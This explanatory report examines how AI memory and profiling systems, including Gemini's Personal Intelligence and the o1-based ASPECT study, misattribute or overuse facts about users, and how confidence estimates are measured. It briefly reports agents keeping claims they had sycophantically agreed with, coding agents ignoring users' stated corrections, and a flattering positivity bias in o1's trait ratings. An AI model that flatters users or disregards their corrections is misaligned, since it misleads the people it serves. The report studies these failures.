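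The end of a relationship often shows up only as a lack of new messages and photos. A search returns records that exist, so it will find an anniversary booking from last year more easily than it will reveal that the messages have stopped. A system can also keep information about temporary states for too long. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant described an AI that still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. Another said "one week is enough" if a passing mood had to be remembered, but preferred that it not be remembered at all.

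Even people find it hard to infer relationships from photos. For *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of searching personal photo albums, human experts labelled the people in each album with "plausible" roles, such as spouse or colleague, based on who appeared together. A sister and a close friend who both come to every party would be hard to tell apart this way.

A system can also fail to use a relationship it has been told about. In an invented scenario from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a user called Aino tells an assistant that Helena is her mother and Eetu her brother. Weeks later, she asks it to return the one item in an order that fits her family-support context. The order contains three logbooks, and the right one is for Helena and Eetu, but the assistant returns a different one.

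### Why the hundredth golf photo doesn't help

Suppose a keen golfer and a devoted parent are equally likely to come home from a weekend with photos of a golf course. The photos then don't change the odds between the two explanations, however many there are. If there are five keen golfers for every such parent, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the golfer both before the first photo and after the hundredth.

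Confidence still rises because the photos make a third possibility less likely, that the person has little to do with golf. Assume that 10% of people are keen golfers, 2% are parents who go only for their child and 88% are neither. On any weekend, half the golfers and half the parents take photos at a golf course, but only 1% of everyone else does. The table shows the probability that someone is a keen golfer after several weekends in a row with golf photos, assuming the weekends are independent. The last column is for a system that counts the parents among everyone else.

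| Weekends with golf photos | Probability of a keen golfer | Probability if the system overlooks the parents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 83.3% | practically 100% |

The correct probability that the album's owner is a golfer stops at 83.3%, because one in six people with such an album is a parent instead. A system that overlooks this possibility is almost certain after two weekends that the owner is a golfer, even when the owner is a parent. Collecting more photos increases its confidence without improving its accuracy.

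An email can help distinguish the golfer from the parent where the photos can't. If an email confirming junior golf lessons is ten times as likely in the parent's inbox as in the golfer's, it lowers the odds that the user is a keen golfer from 5:1 to 5:10, a probability of 33%.

The photos would help if the system checked who is playing. If a picture of the child swinging the club is twice as likely to come from a parent, three such pictures change the odds to 5 to 8, as long as they were taken on separate occasions. Gemini might be able to check this, since users mark their own face in Google Photos.

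The same reasoning applies to other records. A teenager who watches videos on a parent's account every day adds hundreds of entries to its history. If the system attributes them all to the parent, each one adds support for a wrong conclusion about the parent.

### Accounts and devices with several users

*Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) points out that most recommender systems treat each account as one person, although a whole family may use the account on a smart TV. An interviewee in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) found Netflix's suggestions irrelevant because the service mixed their preferences with a relative's.

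It is hard to say how common shared accounts are. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) looked for them using only film ratings. Of 54,000 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each, it identified 4,072, or about 7.5%, with high confidence as belonging to several people. The true proportion could be higher, since people with similar tastes would be hard to tell apart, but accounts with so many ratings may also be shared more often than most. An earlier version, *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012), found that a single profile fitted to a shared account predicted ratings poorly, and that predictions improved when the system knew who was in the household. This fits Neumann and colleagues' finding that data brokers identified gender less accurately in households with children.

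People also share AI assistant accounts. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes owners who let family or friends use their account, colleagues who split the cost, and subscriptions arranged through platforms where the other users are usually strangers. In *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of accounts designed for sharing, people who split the cost often left and others replaced them. A profile built from a shared account could combine several people, including some who no longer use the account.

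A shared device causes the same problem within a single conversation. In a test for *AFA* (2026), two simulated residents took turns questioning one device, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. The researchers scored whether the answers moved closer to the persona of the resident who was asking (positive) or to the other resident's (negative). The score was −0.025 when the system didn't track who was speaking, and +0.018 or +0.020 when it did. These shifts are small, and they don't measure how often a resident would notice a wrong answer. Recognizing the speaker is also difficult. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models that process audio retained what people said more reliably than who said it.

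### How often memory systems supply the wrong fact

The most direct measurements come from tests of the memory systems that supply facts to a language model. Deng and Sinchaisri's *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) used 1,200 unfinished messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at", to check which facts the system retrieved before the model wrote anything.

In about 12% of cases, the retrieved facts included one about the wrong person. All 145 of these errors came from the 223 messages in which a name fitted more than one person, an error rate of 65% for those messages. In 94 of the 145 cases, the right fact still ranked first and the fact about the namesake ranked lower. A model might answer correctly in those cases, but the researchers found that two language models sometimes repeated errors from the retrieved facts.

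Outdated facts appeared in 70.3% of the prompts when the system kept old values alongside new ones, and in none when it replaced the old values. The 70.3% is higher than it would be in ordinary use because the researchers had deliberately revised 80% of the facts.

To replace a fact, a system must identify which old fact a new message revises. Deng and Sinchaisri also tested models on LongMemEval, a public collection of chat histories, without listing the kinds of fact to expect, and the models linked at most 6.2% of revisions to the facts they revised. Linking too freely also causes errors. When the researchers made the system merge 5% of updates with the wrong fact, the current value disappeared for 6.1% of requests. A divorce is probably harder to recognize as a revision than a new meeting time, since people rarely announce it in the words they once used to describe the marriage.

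Garg and colleagues test for a related error by storing a profile of one person, for example that Yuki Tanaka never eats shellfish, and then asking whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. The system should answer that it has no information about Noah Brooks. Across all their tests, which also cover other memory errors, retrieving more memories or using a stronger language model helped little and sometimes made results worse. One reason stronger models helped little is that they can't use details the memory system has already discarded.

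*PAL-Bench* (2026) tests something closer to what Gemini does with photos. Systems must reconstruct 840 facts about album owners, identify 653 people around them, and give a confidence score and supporting photos for every claim. A system gets credit for a relation only if it has also identified the right person. But the albums are synthetic, so they would include a parent who goes to golf courses without liking golf only if the designers had thought of that case.

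### Independent tests of Personal Intelligence

The independent tests of the feature itself are informal. In tremendous.blog's *I tested Google's new Personal Intelligence* (2026), Gemini got an A for finding a photo from a trip to Kentucky but an F for travel information. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reported that users' main complaints about Gemini in July included its reliability with Gmail and Google's other office apps.

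*I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a Tom's Guide review, compares a personal account that used the feature with a work account that didn't. On the personal account, Gemini brought up unrelated personal details "nearly every time". When the reviewer asked for a chicken recipe, for example, Gemini mentioned a book fair where the reviewer was going to promote a book. The answers improved once the reviewer turned the feature off.

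Here the record was about the right person, but it should not have been used for a recipe. Google calls this "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a trip to Australia planned around coffee shops because the user likes them. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that other assistants with memory made similar mistakes because they retrieved irrelevant memories and the models then gave them too much weight. This overuse also makes misattribution more noticeable, since a false inference about golf does little harm unless Gemini acts on it, for example by planning a holiday around golf.

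None of these tests measured how many of Gemini's inferences about a user described someone else. Researchers could measure this by asking users to mark each inferred preference as their own, another person's or out of date.

### Whether corrections last

Woodward suggests correcting Gemini by telling it "I don't like golf". That statement is strong evidence because it distinguishes the golfer from the parent, which more photos can't do. But Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, especially ambiguous ones. In the paper's example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

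The golf photos also stay in the album after the correction. If Gemini later retrieves them but not the correction, it could make the same inference again. To delete the information, users must delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from, according to Google's help page. If they delete the photos instead, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

Research on other assistants suggests that corrections help but don't always last. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had agreed with users' claims and saved them in their notes. Two rounds of instructions to edit the notes reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for another, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. Taking a claim back in conversation, which is closer to what Google tells users to do, worked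 less well than editing the notes. It is unclear whether Gemini changes any stored data when a user corrects it.

The model also has to act on a correction once it is stored. *TellOnce* (2026) tested whether coding agents followed preferences that users had already expressed through corrections. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, the agents still violated those preferences in 57.5% of the relevant checks. Coding preferences differ from tastes in food or sport, so this figure can't be applied to Gemini. The interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* are slightly more encouraging. One participant, whose AI treated them as introverted in every situation, said that explicit corrections could help.

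### When a misattribution reaches advertising

Errors in what Gemini infers about a user may now have effects outside the assistant. Until October 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalized advertisements based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the old and new policies and shows that the new one makes an exception when users make this data available to other Google services that support such advertisements. The exception can cover data shared through Personal Intelligence, according to *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026). Users can disconnect their apps, but data Google has already saved may remain in their Search history.

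Someone who bought heavy metal tickets for their brother could therefore start seeing advertisements for heavy metal concerts. A model that profiled this person from those advertisements, as in the Facebook study by Chen and colleagues, would repeat the mistake of attributing the brother's taste to the buyer.

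## Checking a profile against the person's own judgement: workplace messages

A user who tells Gemini that they don't like golf is almost certainly right, but it is less clear who is right when a model describes someone as dominating conversations and the person disagrees. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) had a language model score how 20 employees of one large organization communicate at work, then asked the employees to compare its scores with their own.

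The model was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced. It read each person's meeting transcripts, group messages and direct messages from the previous 90 days, then filled in the Communication Styles Inventory for that person. This established questionnaire has 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements are grouped into 23 narrow traits, called facets, and the facets into six broad dimensions.

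The system, ASPECT, works in two steps. For each facet, o1 first searches batches of messages for two to five occasions when the person showed that behaviour, and saves short excerpts with notes on the situation. It then uses the excerpts to rate each statement and gives a reason for each rating. If it finds no excerpts for a facet, its statements get a default rating that treats the behaviour as absent.

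Before seeing o1's results, the participants rated themselves on the same 92 statements, thinking only of how they behave at work. They then reviewed both sets of scores side by side, along with the excerpts and o1's reasons. The screen marked gaps of two points or more in red.

### Agreement within one person and between people

Across the 1,840 pairs of ratings, o1 gave the same rating as the participant 23.8% of the time, compared with 20% for ratings picked at random. The average gap was 1.39 points. Answering 3 to every statement would probably have produced a smaller gap, because it would have done worse only if the combined share of 1s and 5s among participants' ratings exceeded the share of 3s by more than 39 percentage points.

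The correlations are more favourable. Within each person, o1's ratings correlated with the self-ratings at 0.39 on average across the 92 statements and at 0.72 across the six dimensions. Shang and colleagues conclude that ASPECT preserves the pattern of relative highs and lows in a person's profile even when the scores are inaccurate.

But much of that shape may be common to everyone. Most people would describe themselves as more talkative than abusive, so a model with no information about a participant could get this part of the profile right. The researchers could check this without new data by comparing each participant's self-ratings with the profiles o1 produced for the other 19. If those mismatched profiles also correlated with the self-ratings at around 0.7, the 0.72 would be almost no evidence that o1 had inferred anything specific to the individual.

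Correlations across participants avoid this problem because they show whether o1 put the participants in the same order as their self-ratings did. They are in the last column of the table.

| Dimension | Includes | o1's score minus self-rating | Average gap | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | talkativeness, humour | +0.99 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Verbal aggressiveness | anger, ridicule | −0.40 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
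| Questioningness | unusual ideas, asking for reasons | +0.23 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Emotionality | worry, sentimentality | −0.05 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Preciseness | structure, thoughtfulness | +1.69 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Impression manipulativeness | flattery, charm | −0.47 | 0.82 | −0.03 |

The correlations average 0.25, which corresponds to putting about 58% of pairs of people in the right order. With 20 people, only the correlation for expressiveness is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The correlations for single facets are often close to zero, and the one for thoughtfulness is −0.26.

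The researchers also tested whether some of the disagreement came from people using the scale differently, for example by avoiding 1s and 5s. They standardized each person's ratings, found the correlations unchanged to three decimals, and concluded that the disagreement was mostly real. But standardizing a person's ratings never changes that person's correlation, so the test would have given this result either way.

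### The lean towards desirable traits

On preciseness, the average size of the gap between o1's ratings and people's self-ratings equals the average difference with direction counted, so o1 must have rated practically every participant as more precise than they rated themselves. It also rated people as less aggressive and less manipulative than they rated themselves. Shang and colleagues call this a consistent positivity bias and suggest two causes. People edit and structure what they write at work, so they look more precise there than they feel. And o1 gives a low rating by default when it finds no evidence of a trait, which flatters people when the trait is a bad one.

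The default also explains some of the agreement. For example, o1 gave one participant a 1 for anger because it found no examples, and this was close to the participant's own rating of 1.75. Inferring a low score from a lack of examples is reasonable for outbursts, which tend to leave a trace in messages, but it works badly for feelings that people hide. One participant said that comments affected them emotionally but that they didn't show it in writing. On defensiveness, which covers being hurt by criticism, o1's scores were 1.80 points below the self-ratings.

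Positivity can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for sentimentality and worry were 0.8 points higher than people gave themselves, and few employees would find that flattering. Emotionality looks almost unbiased in the table only because these high scores and the low scores for defensiveness are large errors that cancel out. A project manager explained that the "worry" o1 had found was risk management.

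Calling any of these gaps a bias in the model assumes that the self-ratings are correct. But when participants changed their ratings after seeing o1's, the researchers often treat the change as correcting a bias in the self-rating. Either the model or the self-rating could be biased in a given case, but the study has no third source to show which.

### How people responded to disagreement

The participants thought aloud as they reviewed each facet, and the researchers sorted 411 of these reviews by outcome. Participants agreed with o1 from the start in 141 reviews (34%) and defended their own rating against o1's in 142 (35%). They adopted o1's score in 31 (8%) and looked for a compromise in 42 (10%). The remaining 55 had no clear outcome. The paper also gives a figure of 24% (99 of 411) for reviews in which participants sought a middle ground, which doesn't match the count of 42. The researchers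 warn that five to ten cases in each category could be wrong, but an error of that size is too small to explain the difference.

In the detailed count, participants moved at least part of the way towards o1's assessment in 73 of 215 clear disagreements, about a third. Some had been reminded of past events. One participant, who had rated themselves as relaxed, recalled feeling "really uneasy at the time" after seeing an excerpt from a tense exchange. Another had underestimated how much they talked and concluded that "the AI was right".

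Others accepted the evidence about their behaviour but disputed the traits inferred from it. One participant agreed that they were humorous but objected to "teasing". Another accepted "charm" but not "flirting", and admitted to directing conversations but said this was part of the job. A colleague made the same point about dominance in meetings, saying that anyone else in the same position would look dominant.

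One compromise was probably a mistake. A participant had rated themselves 1 for ingratiation, which they took to mean sycophancy. ASPECT gave them a 4 and showed them examples of routine compliments. The participant decided they had misunderstood the term and settled on 2 to 3. But the questionnaire's statements on ingratiation describe insincere praise and opinions the speaker doesn't hold. The participant's original reading was closer to the questionnaire than o1's, and routine compliments are not evidence of insincerity.

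### Self-knowledge or deference

Shang and colleagues suggest that ASPECT could make self-assessments more valid by giving people an external anchor. In psychology, an anchor is also a number that biases people's estimates towards it, even when it is irrelevant. Participants could see o1's score while reconsidering their own, so the study can't separate a gain in validity from this bias.

There is some evidence for each. Participants rejected the score in two thirds of the disagreements, so they weren't simply deferring to it, and those who recalled a specific event had learned something from the excerpt. But several of the changes were flattering. One participant decided "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself", and another planned to "bump myself up" for being structured. o1 gave nearly everyone high marks for structure, so this second participant would have received the same encouragement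 whether or not they deserved it. One participant, however, accepted that they came across as more sentimental and worried than they would have liked. The researchers could compare how often people gave way on flattering and unflattering scores, but they don't report this.

A follow-up study could separate the two explanations by having everyone rate themselves twice and varying what they see in between:

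- nothing new, to measure how much people's answers change anyway
- excerpts from their own messages, without scores
- the same excerpts with o1's real scores
- the same excerpts with false scores, for example those of a colleague

If participants moved towards a colleague's scores nearly as often as towards their own, most of the change would be deference. The excerpts would explain the change if participants moved just as far after reading them alone. Participants should give the second rating without seeing any score, and repeating it some weeks later would show whether the change lasts.

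Even excerpts without scores can mislead, because ASPECT instructs o1 to look for occasions when the person showed the behaviour, not for occasions when they could have and didn't. As with the coffee orders, readers need the missing cases to judge how typical the behaviour is. One participant noticed this and asked whether there were 75 examples of short messages for every one or two long ones. A fair test would include a group of people who each read a random sample of their own messages.

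Having the participants' colleagues rate them without seeing either set of scores would also help. If the participants' revised ratings matched their colleagues' ratings more closely than the original ones did, they would have learned something from the review about how they come across.

The study does include one blind comparison. For each of ten invented work situations, participants ranked three replies without knowing how o1's profile had been used. They put the reply based on the ASPECT profile first in 42.5% of cases, a generic reply in 32.5% and a reply based on their own questionnaire answers in 25%. Deference to a visible score can't explain this result, which suggests that the profile contained something personal. But the ASPECT replies also drew on excerpts from the person's messages, and the replies based on self-ratings did not. The excerpts may have made the ASPECT replies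 sound familiar, in which case the scores added little. A reply based on a colleague's profile would have been a useful fourth option.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

Sapkota and colleagues mentioned the Barnum effect as a reason for caution when users accept vague or flattering statements about themselves. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated the effect in a classroom experiment published in 1949. He gave his students a personality test, then gave them all the same text, which each student believed was an individual result. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later experiments found that people consider favourable descriptions truer than unfavourable ones and think the people who wrote them are more skilled.

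People react in much the same way to predictions labelled as coming from an AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then read predictions about their future investing. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, astrology and a personality test, but all were made up. People who received positive predictions gave the AI version an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. They rated the personality version about the same and the astrology version 0.66 points lower. The AI version scored 0.23 points higher for being personal than for being valid, although it contained nothing personal.

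Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower, or about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale, so people were willing to doubt a fictitious prediction when they didn't like it. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical people were less easily convinced. People who found the astrological predictions believable also tended to believe the AI's.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) tested profiles based on real information. At the University of Tartu, 33 people had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on subjects such as a recent mistake or where they would like to travel. A model scored their Big Five traits from the transcripts, and they then filled in a standard 50-question personality test. Participants rated both results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy on every trait, and on average considered the two methods equally accurate.

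However, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, so the two sets would put only about 62% to 70% of pairs of people in the same order. The average scores for those two traits also differed significantly. People still rated both results 4 out of 5, so their ratings aren't very sensitive to accuracy. People who found one result accurate also tended to find the other accurate, as we would expect if some people are easier to please.

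The model's profiles may still have been good. Correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 are higher than those from Facebook posts, perhaps because the questions were designed to bring out each trait. But the study did not include a false profile, such as another participant's, so it doesn't show how far below 4 one would have scored. With 33 people, the study could also have missed a real difference between the methods.

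The same gap affects the studies in which users accepted roughly three quarters of the statements that a system derived from their email, screenshots or chats. None of these studies mixed in statements about somebody else. This makes the Barnum effect a serious concern for claims such as "you communicate in a structured way", which many people would accept about themselves. Specific claims are less affected, since few people would agree that they live in Half Moon Bay if they don't.

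### What people can know about themselves

The evidence suggests that self-ratings are a better standard for some traits than for others. The psychologist Simine Vazire compared self-ratings and friends' ratings with independent measures to find out when each is more accurate. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposes that people judge themselves better on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, while others judge them better on strongly evaluative traits, meaning those that are very good or very bad to have. According to this theory, both can do well on traits that are visible and fairly neutral, such as talkativeness.

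In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that some people overrated their own intelligence and looks while others underrated them, so self-ratings had almost no relation to reality. Friends and family were often more generous than the people themselves, but they still gave the highest ratings to those who deserved them. Vazire and Carlson attribute such blind spots partly to motives that distort how people see themselves and partly to missing information, since nobody sees their own face in a conversation.

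Not every ability fits this pattern. *Believing in one's abilities* summarizes studies that compared people's estimates with their actual abilities. Friends often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, both had some insight into the person's numerical intelligence, and people usually judged their own social abilities better than their friends did.

For ASPECT, the theory implies that how to interpret a disagreement between o1 and a participant depends on the facet. The participant is probably the better judge of whether they think carefully before speaking, but the excerpts deserve more weight on whether they ridicule people. Flattery is the hardest case, because only the participant knows whether their praise was sincere, and they have a reason not to admit it if it wasn't. This may partly explain why o1's scores for impression manipulativeness were unrelated to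 the self-ratings.

Another psychologist, David Funder, proposed the realistic accuracy model, in which an accurate judgement of a person depends on four steps. If any step fails, the judge, whether a friend, a stranger or the person themselves, can be right only by luck. The errors that participants found in ASPECT's profiles fit these steps well.

| Step | What has to happen | Example of a failure in ASPECT |
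|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The person does something that reflects the trait | A presenter talks a lot because the meeting requires it |
| Availability | The judge has access to this behaviour | A team chats informally for five minutes before the recording starts |
| Detection | The judge notices it and reads it correctly | The transcript credits a meeting's host with other people's comments; o1 takes sarcasm literally |
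| Utilization | The judge draws the right conclusion from it | A single example of worry leads to top ratings on every statement about worrying |

A stronger model would probably recognize sarcasm more often and draw weaker conclusions from a single example. It would still have no record of the five minutes before the recording, and no amount of meeting text would show how a presenter behaves at dinner. Some traits are also easier for any judge to assess. *Personality Comparison between Lethal and Non-lethal Intimate Partner Violence Perpetrators* applies Funder's idea of a "good trait" to interviewers, who judged extraversion more accurately than the less visible trait of psychoticism. ASPECT likewise did best on expressiveness.

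### Acquaintances as judges

If the person isn't always the best judge, friends and colleagues are the obvious alternative. According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a 1996 study tested how well self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings predicted people's later behaviour in a laboratory. The acquaintances' ratings did better in nearly every comparison, including those for assertiveness, talkativeness and making jokes. Vazire is more cautious in a project report summarising several studies, writing that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

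Even people who have known someone for many years often disagree with how that person rates themselves. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* reports ratings from friends, relatives, partners and colleagues who had known the participants for 14 years on average. Their ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.28 to 0.47, depending on the facet of intellectual humility. o1's average of 0.25 from three months of work messages is only slightly below this range, although the traits were different.

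*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that acquaintances have knowledge that strangers lack. The study used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to make Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, imitate the volunteer in five different ways. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply and the five imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Half of the 60 questions were about everyday matters and half were about opinions. Five strangers did the same ranking with only a short profile of the volunteer.

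The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers clearly preferred one imitation to the real reply. It came from the untrained model with a memory of past messages, a method the friends found among the least convincing. Strangers' views of what is typical of a person can therefore be a poor guide to what the person is like. This is a reason for caution about studies such as the Reddit tests, in which researchers judged profiles of people they had never met.

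However, the published significance tests imply that the friends ranked the real reply above the best imitation in somewhat under 60% of comparisons. The study also covers only one volunteer, and a larger model's imitations might have fooled the friends more often.

In another experiment, friends did little better than chance at telling a person from an imitator. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends played a game in which one chatted with the other two under aliases. One of the two behaved naturally, the other imitated that person, and the first friend had to work out which was which. The friends were right in 17 of 30 rounds. In a later study, the imitator was Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten years of the lead author's messages, and the author's friends picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from guessing.

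The game was difficult by design, because the players had only ten minutes and had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper. But the results also show that friends can be overconfident. In the all-human rounds, their confidence averaged 80%, but they were right 57% of the time. They were more confident when they were right (86%) than when they were wrong (72%), yet their Brier score works out at about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving 50% confidence every time.

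### Later behaviour

When a trait implies that a person will do something observable, their behaviour is the most direct standard. ASPECT could have counted each participant's share of the words in the next month's meeting transcripts. That would show whether o1's score or the self-rating better predicts who talks most, without relying on anyone's opinion of the result. But a count can't show whether someone thinks carefully before speaking, and it would miss anything the transcripts leave out.

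How a question is asked also affects how well people's answers match their behaviour. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) linked questionnaires from 114 American Reddit users to nearly 57,000 of their comments. One question was how often they post uncivil comments on social media, while a much longer part of the questionnaire measured "dark" traits, including callous manipulation, a sense of entitlement and pleasure in other people's suffering. An automated classifier scored each comment's toxicity.

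People who said they were often uncivil wrote more toxic comments. So did those who said they were often the target of incivility, perhaps because hostile exchanges tend to go both ways. But scores for dark traits had no significant correlation with the toxicity of a person's typical comment after correcting for the number of tests. The result was the same for more specific measures, such as threats or attacks on someone's identity.

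The trait scores did predict what people said about their behaviour. For example, callous manipulation correlated at 0.34 with self-described incivility. With questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that people who score high on this trait are nastier online. But two self-reports can correlate because people who are willing to admit to one bad thing will also admit to another. Checking against actual behaviour rules out that explanation.

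With 114 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.31 to 0.34, so weaker links between dark traits and toxicity may exist. Some participants may also behave worse on other platforms than on Reddit. Still, the result suggests that people can report their own specific behaviours fairly accurately, at least when those behaviours leave a public record. Users checking a system's inferences might therefore give better answers to "Do you often interrupt people in meetings?" than to "Are you domineering?"

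### Combining several imperfect sources

If no single source is the truth, agreement between several can at least show how good each of them is. Suppose that a person's own rating, a friend's rating and a model's rating each reflect the real trait plus some error, and that the three errors are unrelated. The correlation between any two sources is then the product of their correlations with the trait. With three sources there are three such products, which is enough to solve for each source. For the self-rating, the correlation with the real trait is

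√(r₁ × r₂ / r₃)

where r₁ is the correlation between self and model, r₂ between self and friend, and r₃ between model and friend.

Peters and Matz's study of Facebook posts provides all three figures for GPT-4: 0.31 for r₁, 0.30 for r₂ and 0.28 for r₃. The formula then gives correlations with the real trait of 0.58 for self-reports, 0.54 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for friends. On these assumptions, GPT-4's low correlation with self-reports is due as much to errors in the self-reports as to errors in GPT-4's ratings. Averaging the three ratings would raise the correlation with the trait to about 0.75.

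These figures are rough, since the friends rated only 68 people. The assumption of unrelated errors is also doubtful, because the way someone presents themselves on Facebook may have misled both GPT-4 and the friends. Shared errors raise r₃, so the formula overstates the accuracy of the model and the friends and understates that of the self-reports. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites an older finding that peers agree with one another more than with the person they are judging. The peers may all know something the person doesn't, or they may all have seen the same side of that person.

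A second opinion is therefore more useful from a colleague who knows the presenter in a different setting, such as a project where someone else does the talking. A colleague who attends the same meetings that ASPECT analysed would also see the presenter talking at length, and might also conclude that they are talkative.

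## When a stated confidence tells true inferences from false ones

People who use an inferred profile rarely have a colleague's rating or a later log to check it against, so often their only guide is the confidence the model attaches to each inference. That confidence helps only if it is higher for true inferences than for false ones, which depends partly on how it is obtained.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

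The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for a number along with it. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so answers given a confidence of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

A second way is to read the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token. If it gives "Melbourne" a probability of 0.7 as someone's home city, the 0.7 can serve as its confidence. For an answer of n tokens, researchers often use the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. These probabilities depend on wording as well as content, so a model may divide its probability between "Melbourne" and "Victoria's capital" even though both name the same city. Most commercial services also don't reveal token probabilities.

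*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines the two. The method takes the probability of each digit that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, and averages the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by those probabilities. If a model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and the digit 5 a probability of 40%, it will usually print 0.9, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79.

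A third way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The fourth is to audit the answer by giving it back to the model in a new request and asking whether it is right or whether the evidence supports it.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on general knowledge. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 99 trivia questions. AUROC in the table is the pairwise measure of discrimination introduced earlier, with 0.5 as chance. In the last row, every answer has the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

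| Method | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | DeepSeek Flash, Brier score | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Audit in a second request | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Constant guess | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Stated confidence did well for both models. DeepSeek's audit also ranked the answers well, but its confidence averaged 78% when 91% of the answers were right, so its Brier score was worse than that of a constant guess. Correcting for this underconfidence could fix that.

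Agreement was the weakest method because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the ranking of the methods could easily change in a larger test.

When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the same answers. Stated confidence may be even less useful in smaller models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

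Token probabilities are just as sensitive to the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open-weight models and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question, with an AUROC of 0.57, and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, which was better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. This reversal was statistically clear in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

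Stated confidence that separates right from wrong answers on trivia may not do the same for inferences about people. The answer to a trivia question is probably in the training text, and a model may have some signal of whether it learned that answer. The training text doesn't show whether a particular stranger lives alone, so the model's confidence has to depend on how much the stranger's records reveal.

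For some inferences about people, even the answer changes from run to run. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models repeatedly score the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the caller's state and the interaction. Only 31 measures met the reliability criteria. Some of the others became stable after averaging, but a single score was too unstable to guide a system's response to a caller. Stability is also necessary but not sufficient, since Gemini's ratings of Facebook users were consistent but inaccurate.

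### MirageBench: models that audit their own claims

*The Personalization Mirage*, published in August 2026, tests audits of claims about individual people. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented personas with 15 attributes each, but the models are given only three facts about each one. One persona is a software engineer at a Seattle startup who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models did six tasks for every persona, such as writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday present and describing the persona's home.

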